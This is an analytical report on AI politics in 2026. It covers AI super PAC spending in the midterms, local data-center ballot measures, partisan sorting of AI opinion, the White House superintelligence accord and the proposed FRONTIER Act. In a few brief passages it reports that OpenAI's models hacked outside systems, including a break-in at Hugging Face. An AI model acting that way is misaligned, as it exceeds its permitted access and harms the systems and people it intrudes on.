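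The election was a poor test of whether public opinion beats money, because the industry spent little in contested races and its ads often avoided AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", while another ad supported a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan concerns AI. Voters have not yet heard a long, well-funded argument against a particular safety law, so the polling majority for regulation is largely untested.

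The Democratic wave is a simpler explanation for who won. By the day after the election, Democrats had taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including one in Kansas that they had last won in 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Gage puts their House gains at more than 40 seats. Most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost, which would be hard to explain if their positions on AI, or the AI money behind them, had decided the races.

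The general-election races in which both sides took an interest show the same pattern.

| District | Leading the Future | Safety or populist groups | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida 25th | Backed Moskowitz, a Democrat | Public First backed Scott Singer, a Republican | Singer |
| Montana 1st | Backed Flint, a Republican | Guardrails Alliance opposed Flint | Flint |
| North Carolina 1st | Backed Buckhout, a Republican, in the primary | Guardrails Alliance opposed Buckhout | Buckhout |
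| California 34th | Backed Gomez, a Democrat | Guardrails Alliance opposed Gomez | Gomez |

In the first three, the Republican lost regardless of which side had offered support. Only Gomez's defeat needs another explanation.

The wave and public opinion about AI may be related causes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win, and that anger probably did help in some places. But it is unlikely to have produced much of a national swing, because very few voters consider AI their top issue and residents of both Republican and Democratic cities have fought data centers (Times Republican, *Voters across the country reject data centers*, 2026).

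The evidence that safety money simply beat industry money is weaker. The safety side spent more overall and won three of the four races in the table, but the party wave favored it in two of those wins, and it lost the New York primary, where it had its largest financial advantage. The spending may have done more to reassure legislators that a network would defend them if the industry attacked.

The wave therefore best explains the results, and public opinion helps explain why Leading the Future stayed out of most close races. One election is not enough to measure the effect of either precisely.

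### Small groups of intense voters

In October, Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network, argued that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small part of the electorate. On this view, AI doesn't have to be a leading issue to have political influence. A legislator might safely ignore a mild preference for regulation among 60% of voters, but would find it harder to ignore the 1% who will vote on nothing else.

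But in a House race with 300,000 votes, the New York Times/Siena poll's figure of under 0.5% would mean fewer than 1,500 people, who could decide only an extremely close contest by themselves.

Voters who put AI first would usually have to be one of several groups in a coalition, which is why Carson talks about stitching. This is hard because the other groups want different things, and some AI voters may care only about data centers.

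Strongly committed supporters donate and volunteer as well as vote, and they turn out for primaries, where fewer people take part. Very few OpenAI employees gave to the Guardrails Alliance, but those who did helped to embarrass their company's president.

"We showed our might," Carson said after the election. The results don't settle whether the theory is right, since nobody has published a count of how voters who put AI first voted. It would also be hard to find a seat that those voters decided, because so many seats changed hands in a national swing.

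### What voters decided about data centers

The local votes on data centers are far better evidence of what people think about a specific question. Voters took the restrictive side in 40 of the 41 measures counted by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Another tracker counted 44 of 45 (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). The trackers evidently included different measures, but both recorded only one industry victory.

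Ballotpedia's total covers several kinds of measure. Voters approved 27 that directly limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Two measures in Illinois only stated an opinion. Voters in some other places rejected measures that would have supported construction.

Binding local measures were a very efficient way to turn opinion into rules, because they don't need approval from a committee, a legislature or a governor, where most bills fail. Advocates on catastrophic risk can't easily copy this method. A town can refuse to let a company build without knowing anything about AI, but to require safety tests it would need experts and some power over a company based elsewhere.

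The 40 victories also overstate how strongly the country opposes data centers, since most of these votes took place where residents were already fighting a project or feared one. Opposition is still broad. A UMass Amherst poll cited by the Times Republican found that only 11% of Americans would support an AI data center in their own community. The article lists activists' concerns as energy costs, pollution, water, noise and the loss of farmland, but doesn't include catastrophic risk.

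The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105. It would have required an independent review of technical information about large projects, more public disclosure, a hearing and written reasons for approval. The measure resembled a frontier AI law more than a construction ban does, but its defeat is weak evidence that voters dislike oversight. It wouldn't have affected the data center already under construction, and the mayor said its requirements would be too expensive for such a small city. Residents who supported the measure blamed its defeat on a campaign by opponents, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

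Local bans might slow AI development if they became common enough to create a shortage of sites. A few dozen towns can't do that, because companies can build elsewhere. The bans may also encourage companies to deal with local complaints. After the vote, OpenAI and others were promoting data centers by promising community benefits. OpenAI also supports a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to work with local politicians on data center standards and head off future moratoriums. Lower electricity bills and quieter buildings could satisfy many who voted for restrictions, but they wouldn't make the models any safer.

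A few candidates talked to voters about AI catastrophe. In a Montana campaign ad, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won the Senate race after calling for a ban on superintelligence, although the pro-AI group Alliance for a Better Future had spent about $1 million supporting his Republican opponent. Because of the wave, it is impossible to say whether his position won him any votes, but it evidently didn't lose him enough to change the result.

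## Support in both parties and the risk of partisan sorting

Both candidates in Michigan's Senate race said AI development should slow down. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), Mike Rogers, the Republican ally of President Trump who lost to Abdul El-Sayed, said in September that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him. Partisan sorting, in which positions on an issue come to line up with party membership, could end such agreement. By late 2026 sorting had begun on how fast AI is moving and whom to trust with it, but it had hardly affected voters' support for safety rules.

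### How an issue becomes partisan

Most people have little time to study policy, so they often borrow positions from politicians they already like. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used repeated surveys of the same people and found that voters seldom switch candidates over a policy. More often they choose a candidate first and then adopt that candidate's views. In an experiment for *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump took the liberal side of a policy question and others that he took the conservative side. Both groups moved toward the position they thought was his.

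Climate change shows how far partisan sorting can go. In 1997 Gallup found that about half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans, and by 2021 the gap was more than 50 points. Voters in both parties had access to the same science, so it can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

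In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins compared polls from 2002 to 2010 with several possible causes of changes in opinion. What party leaders said and how they voted mattered a great deal, as did the economy, while new scientific information mattered very little. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republican leaders at first appeared rarely in climate coverage and gave mixed messages, while Democratic leaders appeared often and took a clear side. Republican voters seem to have moved away from the Democrats more than they followed their own leaders.

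If opinion on AI works the same way, Democrats could turn it into a partisan issue without any help from Republican politicians.

The split also made climate law fragile. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, without any Republican votes. Three years later Republicans ended many of its subsidies early, in the tax bill from which the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws.

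### Where voters in the two parties differ

Pew has repeated some of its AI questions often enough to show a trend. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives the figures for general worry, and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers confidence in the government and in companies. The other polls below each measured opinion at one point in time. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents AP-NORC's September survey, and *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* (ScienceBlog) reports one by the Annenberg center. Gallup and the AI Policy Institute asked about safety rules.

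| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 46% | 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Same question | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% | Pew Research Center |
| Same question | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | Pew Research Center |
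| Same question | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | Pew Research Center |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 2025 | 88% | 79% | Gallup |
| Guaranteed off switch | June 2026 | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government has done too little about AI | 2026 | 77% | 53% | ScienceBlog |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | Labow |

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 the two parties were level. Pew Research Center (2026) put the national figure at 52% a year later, almost unchanged. But the parties can diverge even when the national figure is steady. Distrust of AI companies stayed at 59% from 2024 to 2026, while Democrats became more distrustful and Republicans less so.

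The 29-point swing in confidence in the government is the largest in the table, but it probably has more to do with the president than with AI. Joe Biden was in office for the first reading and Donald Trump for the second. If a Democrat wins in 2028, the gap between the parties may reverse again.

The change in views of companies is harder to explain away. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the gap between the parties' ratings of OpenAI in the Axios Harris poll grew from one point in 2024 to 12 points, the same size as the gap Pew found on companies. Many Democrats may now see the AI companies as allies of Trump.

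The parties remain close on rules to keep AI under human control. Labow found that similar shares of each party wanted the government to make human control a high priority, but the parties differed more on the environment and competition with other countries. The AI Policy Institute found the parties only one point apart on whether companies should wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can control it.

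The institute's sample is too small to measure such gaps precisely. It included about 339 Republicans, and its weighting adds uncertainty. If it had a similar number of Democrats, a gap of less than seven to ten points, depending on the question, could easily be chance. Only the 11-point gap on export controls, which Republicans favored more, clearly exceeds that range. According to one of the institute's charts, more than 65% of Republicans supported every oversight measure it tested, but elsewhere the report puts Republican support at 61% for government-led safety standards and 49% for coordination with allies.

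Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job.

### What legislators do

Voters can agree on a rule while their representatives split over it. California's SB 53 passed its first Senate vote unanimously, before it contained frontier safety rules. With those rules added, it got 29 votes in the Senate, where Democrats held 30 seats, and 59 in the Assembly, where they held 60. Those totals are consistent with a nearly party-line vote.

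Few frontier AI bills in Congress have reached a vote, so sponsorship is better evidence of party support. The narrower bills tend to have sponsors from both parties. Basu reports that John Thune, who led the Senate's Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a requirement to test for catastrophic risks and report them. The kill-switch bill also had supporters in both parties. By contrast, Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations.

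Some Republicans have been willing to defy the White House. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that the administration told Utah Republicans it categorically opposed an AI safety bill there, and that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had criticized the call to ban superintelligence, told Politico that Republican voters were "by and large" not convinced that having no regulation was best.

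Democrats have resisted compromises too. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft in June 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* says House Democrats were likely to oppose GAAIA, a federal framework, because they didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms. A party can therefore reject a bill its own voters would like because the other party would share the credit. Republican leaders in the House were reportedly skeptical of GAAIA as well.

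### Public First's bet on both parties

Public First is the main attempt to prevent partisan sorting by giving each party its own source of campaign money. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. In a press release quoted by Axios, Stewart said that protecting children and workers and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues".

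In the general election, the Democratic half did well. Gage names four winners it backed: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Of the five Republicans she names, four lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. The fifth, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won.

Republicans with the opposite backing did no better. With Leading the Future's three losers in close races and the three Senate candidates supported by its conservative ally, Alliance for a Better Future, added to the count, ten of eleven Republicans lost. *Final Thoughts on Progressives' Biggest Night in a Generation* (vanden Heuvel, 2026) reports that Democrats also won at least five of the six Senate seats that a leading forecaster had rated toss-ups. The results therefore provide almost no evidence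 that Republican voters punished candidates for supporting AI safeguards.

They don't show that voters rewarded such candidates either. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that ads from both Public First and Leading the Future largely avoided AI, so many voters who saw Public First's ads could not have learned from them what the group wanted.

A group that backs candidates in both parties will have allies whichever party wins, but it should expect its candidates in one party to do badly in a wave year. De La Cruz and Mealer ran in districts that the Texas legislature had redrawn in 2025 to elect Republicans, so in an ordinary year both might well have won. If 2028 or 2030 is a good year for Republicans, the group's Republican candidates could win and its Democrats lose.

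Still, Public First wanted Republican members who would argue for AI safeguards within their own party, and the losses left it with fewer of them. It also supported Singer against a Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won and will sit in the new majority. Ron Conway's break with Fairshake shows how strongly people who care more about their party than about the issue can object to a group backing the other party's candidate.

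Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance targeted almost only Republicans in November. A Republican legislator could reasonably conclude that groups favoring AI regulation mainly want to defeat Republicans, even though Public First spent money to show otherwise.

### Pressures toward sorting

The strongest pressure toward partisan sorting comes from Democrats who think the issue wins elections. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports on a study of 21 possible presidential candidates. Their posts on X about technology nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October, and mentions in their press releases nearly tripled. Only jobs and the economy came up more often in the releases. A nonprofit that wants technology regulation commissioned the study. The most common subjects were data centers and phone bans in schools, so the study is weak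 evidence of interest in frontier AI.

The change was recent. In September, *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) still found party leaders reluctant to take up the fight despite strategists' advice. By election night, the message had spread. Sherrod Brown, after winning Ohio's Senate seat, said "I do not work for data centers" in one of the victory speeches collected in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026).

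Trump pulls Republicans toward the industry, but his statements have been inconsistent. In June 2026 he asked developers to submit models voluntarily for security reviews, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports. On September 13, during the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation, he blamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen". The Associated Press reported the next day that he had called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. By the end of the month he had signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, and in October he created the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they kept the US ahead of China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

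Trump's tone changed much more than his policy, since he never endorsed a binding safety standard. But tone matters for partisan sorting, because Republican voters can't adopt the president's view of AI risk if they can't tell what it is. Many also don't seem inclined to adopt it. Only 31% of adults in Labow's poll approved of his handling of AI, and that share would be much higher if nearly all Republicans and Republican-leaning independents approved.

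### Pressures against it

Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley distrust large technology companies, which gives Republicans their own reason to regulate AI. Hawley opened an investigation into AI's "existential risk" in 2026. But the same distrust can make conservatives doubt the companies' warnings about AI. In 2024 the AI Safety Newsletter noted that J.D. Vance, then a senator, had accused big technology companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to get rules that would hold back competitors. David Sacks and House Speaker Mike Johnson made the related argument in September 2026 that companies worried about the pace of development could slow down without Congress.

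Religious leaders are also hard to dismiss as partisans. Pope Leo XIV has said he chose his name partly because of the upheaval AI may bring. In May 2025 the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who had both advised Trump, urged him to support useful AI tools but avoid machines that nobody could control. These men can reach conservative audiences that scientists can't, but it is unclear how many voters or officials they have persuaded.

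National security is the argument Republican politicians use most easily. By May 2026, new models' hacking abilities had made AI safety far more visible in Washington, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. American and Chinese leaders discussed the subject in Beijing that month. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support government testing for national-security risks (65% to 56%) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%).

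Concern about China gives voters a reason to support security tests that guard against Chinese hackers, but also a reason to oppose a pause that could let China get ahead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to value the lead over China. Democrats and Republicans also already disagree about international agreements. A May poll in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act alone.

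### How much wording can do

In ARI (2026), a poll of Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 85% favored independent audits to check that AI systems don't pose "major national security risks". Advocates often hope that the right wording will win over Republicans, but the poll doesn't show that the security wording produced this support, because it gives no result for the same question without it. Another question offered two ways to handle risky AI systems, either a safety review like the one for new medicines or government approval before release. Both were forms of regulation, so it is unsurprising that 91% chose one of them.

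Experiments that randomly assign the wording are more informative, but those on climate change have produced conflicting results. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection when a message presented pollution as a contamination of something pure, but not when it stressed harm. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found that describing climate policy in terms of its other benefits, such as economic ones, did not increase support.

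Outside an experiment, people who hear an advocate's message also hear from politicians. Barber and Pope's results suggest that a Republican who reads a good security argument for audits may still oppose them after hearing that Trump opposes them. Who endorses a bill probably matters more than how advocates describe it, which is a reason to seek Republican sponsors before choosing slogans.

### Whether to stay bipartisan

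The first reason to stay bipartisan is the number of votes needed in Congress. Democrats had 47 senators before the midterms and gained at least seven seats. If they lost none of their own, they will start 2027 with at least 54 and need up to six Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto by Trump would take as many as 13 Republican senators, as well as two-thirds of the House.

Democrats passed climate policy in the Inflation Reduction Act with a simple majority, rather than 60 votes, because the bill consisted largely of taxes and spending. That route would be of little use for AI. A duty to test models or withhold dangerous ones is a regulation, and the Byrd Rule would probably exclude it. The same rule put the first version of the ban on state AI laws at risk. A law that one party passes alone is also an obvious target when the other takes power.

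The argument against bipartisanship is that an issue with supporters in both parties may be a priority for neither. A party that sees AI safety as its own cause will give it hearings and floor time, and its leaders can threaten members who side with the industry. Bipartisanship also limits what advocates can ask for, since the proposals with sponsors in both parties are mostly for disclosure, testing and an off switch. In states that one party controls, bipartisan support may not be necessary. California and New York, the first states to regulate frontier AI, both have large Democratic majorities.

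The argument for making AI risk a Democratic issue is weak for federal law at least until January 2029, when Trump leaves office. It also depends on Democrats wanting the right policies. They have been much more enthusiastic about taking up data centers than model testing, and Basu describes them as divided over whether to stop AI development altogether. A Democratic campaign against the industry could lose the advocates Republican support and leave frontier models unregulated.

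According to Transformer, Anton Leicht argued for accepting GAAIA because it would start building the government's capacity to oversee AI, while holding out for a Democratic Congress would lose time. Democrats have since taken control of Congress, but the president is the same.

Competition between the parties might do more for the advocates than either strategy. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first White House press secretary, urges Republicans to write Trump's voluntary commitments into law so that they can win the issue by 2028. This would let them regulate AI without conceding that Democrats had been right. The commitments are much weaker than most advocates want, but a Republican who had voted to make them binding would find it harder to argue later that AI companies should face no federal rules.

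## No national frontier law yet: Washington and London in 2026

Sean Spicer's idea of writing President Trump's voluntary commitments into law would fill a gap, because in early December 2026 neither the United States nor Britain had a national law requiring frontier AI companies to guard against catastrophe. American developers' binding duties come from states such as California and from the European Union, whose rules for the largest general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. General laws against hacking or negligence also cover AI companies, but mostly after someone has been harmed. The US government has a one-page agreement instead of a statute, and the British government promised in 2024 to legislate but has not yet done so.

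### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The name is misleading because Trump had just ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The accord covers today's frontier models as well as the smarter-than-human systems that scientists had asked governments to ban.

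Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord's signers promised "four layers of controls and auditing". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, these include internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

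The dates came later from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October and put under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have chosen their auditors before anyone has settled the standards.

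A company that misses these dates will face no fine under the accord. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception case against a company that made a specific public promise and secretly broke it, or investors could sue. But a page of general promises provides little basis for either kind of case.

The accord also relies heavily on people inside the companies. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under a voluntary agreement, executives can ignore their internal safety team. An outside auditor is harder to ignore, especially if the government also receives the findings.

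### What produced the accord

Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The timing supports this. Trump hosted the signing about two weeks after his "hoax" remark, and in between, members of Congress were demanding legislation with an election weeks away.

The advocates had helped create that pressure, and the accord includes one of their old demands, outside audits. Legislators had dropped the audit requirement from both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but six companies were now promising audits voluntarily.

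But the accord also suited people who wanted no law. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for both views. According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

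The companies also had commercial reasons to sign. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Both needed to reassure people about safety, and a voluntary accord was an easy way to do it. The incidents probably explain why the White House acted that month, and the wishes of Trump and the industry explain why it chose an agreement that nobody could enforce.

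### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main proposal for a binding law is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft they released in June. The bill's duties increase with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
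|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety plan that meets federal minimum requirements; have a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
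| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months. A company that broke the transparency or verification rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, or about $30 million for a single violation lasting a month. California's SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, but doesn't multiply that by the number of days.

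The FRONTIER Act's definition of a reportable incident is also broader than California's in that it includes "loss of control" of a model even if no one is hurt. California officials judged that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell below their threshold. It might have counted under the FRONTIER Act, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no American law grants now. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

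These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A secretary unwilling to issue them could therefore leave the government without a remedy.

The standard for the largest companies is weaker than it sounds. Under the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model promised $500 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is

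0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

so on a simple calculation the model would pass, even though few people would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster. The bill doesn't require this calculation, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk either.

Another weakness is that the new official in charge of the rules could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Congress would then have to pass another law to cover it.

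### The price in state law

In return, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says this clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, but the July bill's preemption clause has no end date.

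California could argue that the word "new" doesn't cover SB 53's duties because they were in force before Congress acted. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, and a court might have to decide.

From an advocate's point of view, the clause may also stop the wrong laws. It covers disclosure, auditing and reporting, which make up most of SB 53. It doesn't clearly cover a state law that forbids releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done. Read literally, it would preempt the laws that states have passed but still allow the kind that governors have refused to sign. Companies would certainly dispute that reading.

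Advocates therefore have to compare a stronger federal bill with weaker state laws that already exist. The bill, with its minimum requirements, licensed assessors and emergency orders, would be better than SB 53 if the Commerce Department enforced it. But if the department did little, states would have lost much of their power to act in its place. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general enforce many of its duties.

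The preemption clause has annoyed members of Trahan's party in the House, and an earlier version brought her what Mollenkamp called "significant pushback". A safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Where the bill stopped

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and OpenAI supported key parts of it. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, but the more important one, Energy and Commerce, hadn't scheduled a vote by mid-September. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, who had put the ban on state AI laws into the 2025 tax bill, said a vote might have to wait until the next year. "I think a bill of that magnitude needs work," he told Politico in an interview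 reposted in Mark's *No AI regulation until next year* (2026).

House leaders did not want to act quickly either. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted members to "resist Congress jumping in" with an emergency moratorium (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Some Democrats asked him to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Instead, the House left early and planned to return after the midterms (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

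Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lobbying may have contributed to the delay, but support from a company as large as OpenAI did not get the FRONTIER Act a committee vote.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will die, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

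### The votes needed in 2027

Democrats will choose the committee chairs in the new Congress and decide which bills reach the floor, which removes one obstacle immediately. The morning after the election, Hashim wrote that Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. The table uses those projections and assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
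|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |

With 54 Democratic senators, a bill would need six Republican votes in the Senate if the president supported it and 13 to override a veto. Each Democrat who voted no would raise the number of Republicans needed by one. Under Hashim's projections, a president's signature would therefore reduce the number of Republican votes needed by at least 36, with 29 in the House and seven in the Senate.

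Hashim predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027. He expects it to include mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption of state laws. He reasons that Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat, that AI companies will soften their opposition, and that Trump might sign because he hates losing.

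Each part of this is plausible, but all of it has to happen. If a bill had an 80% chance of passing the House, then the same chance in the Senate, and then the same chance of getting Trump's signature, it would have about a 51% chance of becoming law. For the Senate and the signature, 80% is generous. Two weeks after Hashim wrote, Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed robust regulation. Democrats may also use their new power in the House to write a tougher bill, which would make Republican votes in the Senate harder to find.

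Sponsors could improve their odds by attaching AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it didn't repeal the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Congress overrode the veto 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. Members were defending military pay and programs, so they would have had reason to override it whatever they thought of the liability law. A frontier AI rule in a defense bill could be protected from a veto in the same way, though Republican leaders would try to keep it out of the bill.

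### Britain's missing bill

British elections cost much less than American ones. A party that contests every seat in Great Britain may spend at most about £34 million (roughly $45 million) on its national campaign. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than that on Ohio's Senate race in 2026. British law also bans paid political advertising on television and radio, so a group like Leading the Future could not run broadcast ads there as it did against Alex Bores.

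A British government with a majority also faces few institutions that can block its bills. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024, after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By convention, the House of Lords doesn't block bills that carry out a government's manifesto promises.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the British government's plans, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and they listed no AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill the following year would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June, the paper reported, they were planning a larger bill that would also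 cover copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. Britain still had no frontier AI law in early December 2026.

In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported banning smarter-than-human AI. The first question has the same weakness as the American poll question about an off switch.

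ControlAI emailed legislators in Parliament, offered to brief them and asked them to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, wrote in May 2025 that she had met more than 70 legislators in about half a year and that most knew little about the risks. About one in three of those the group briefed agreed to sign. The statement had 16 signatories in February 2025 and more than 100 by December.

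That is an impressive result for a small group, and it suggests that advocates can get a hearing without much money. But the signers include peers and members of the devolved legislatures, and even if all of the first 100 had been MPs, they would have made up only 15% of the Commons. They also had no power over the timetable. The government controls most of the time for debating bills, so ControlAI still needed to persuade a few ministers.

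### Whether money is the main obstacle

The British case is strong evidence that a frontier AI bill can stall without heavy election spending. Like Britain, the European Union has no super PACs, but it did pass a law, so campaign advertising doesn't explain the difference between them.

Money may still have mattered in London. Companies can lobby ministers there, and the public doesn't know how much AI companies spend on it, because the lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby for clients and doesn't show their fees. Companies' lobbying and donations in the United States could also have influenced British policy, if they helped shape Trump's views and British ministers delayed a bill to avoid offending him.

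The larger sums were investments. In September 2025 American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, about 900 times what a party may spend on a national campaign. The government had made economic growth its main goal, so it had an obvious reason not to upset them. The companies were unlikely to abandon billions of pounds' worth of data centers over a testing requirement, but even a small risk of losing a large investment can worry a minister more than a small risk of a catastrophe that might happen when someone else is in office.

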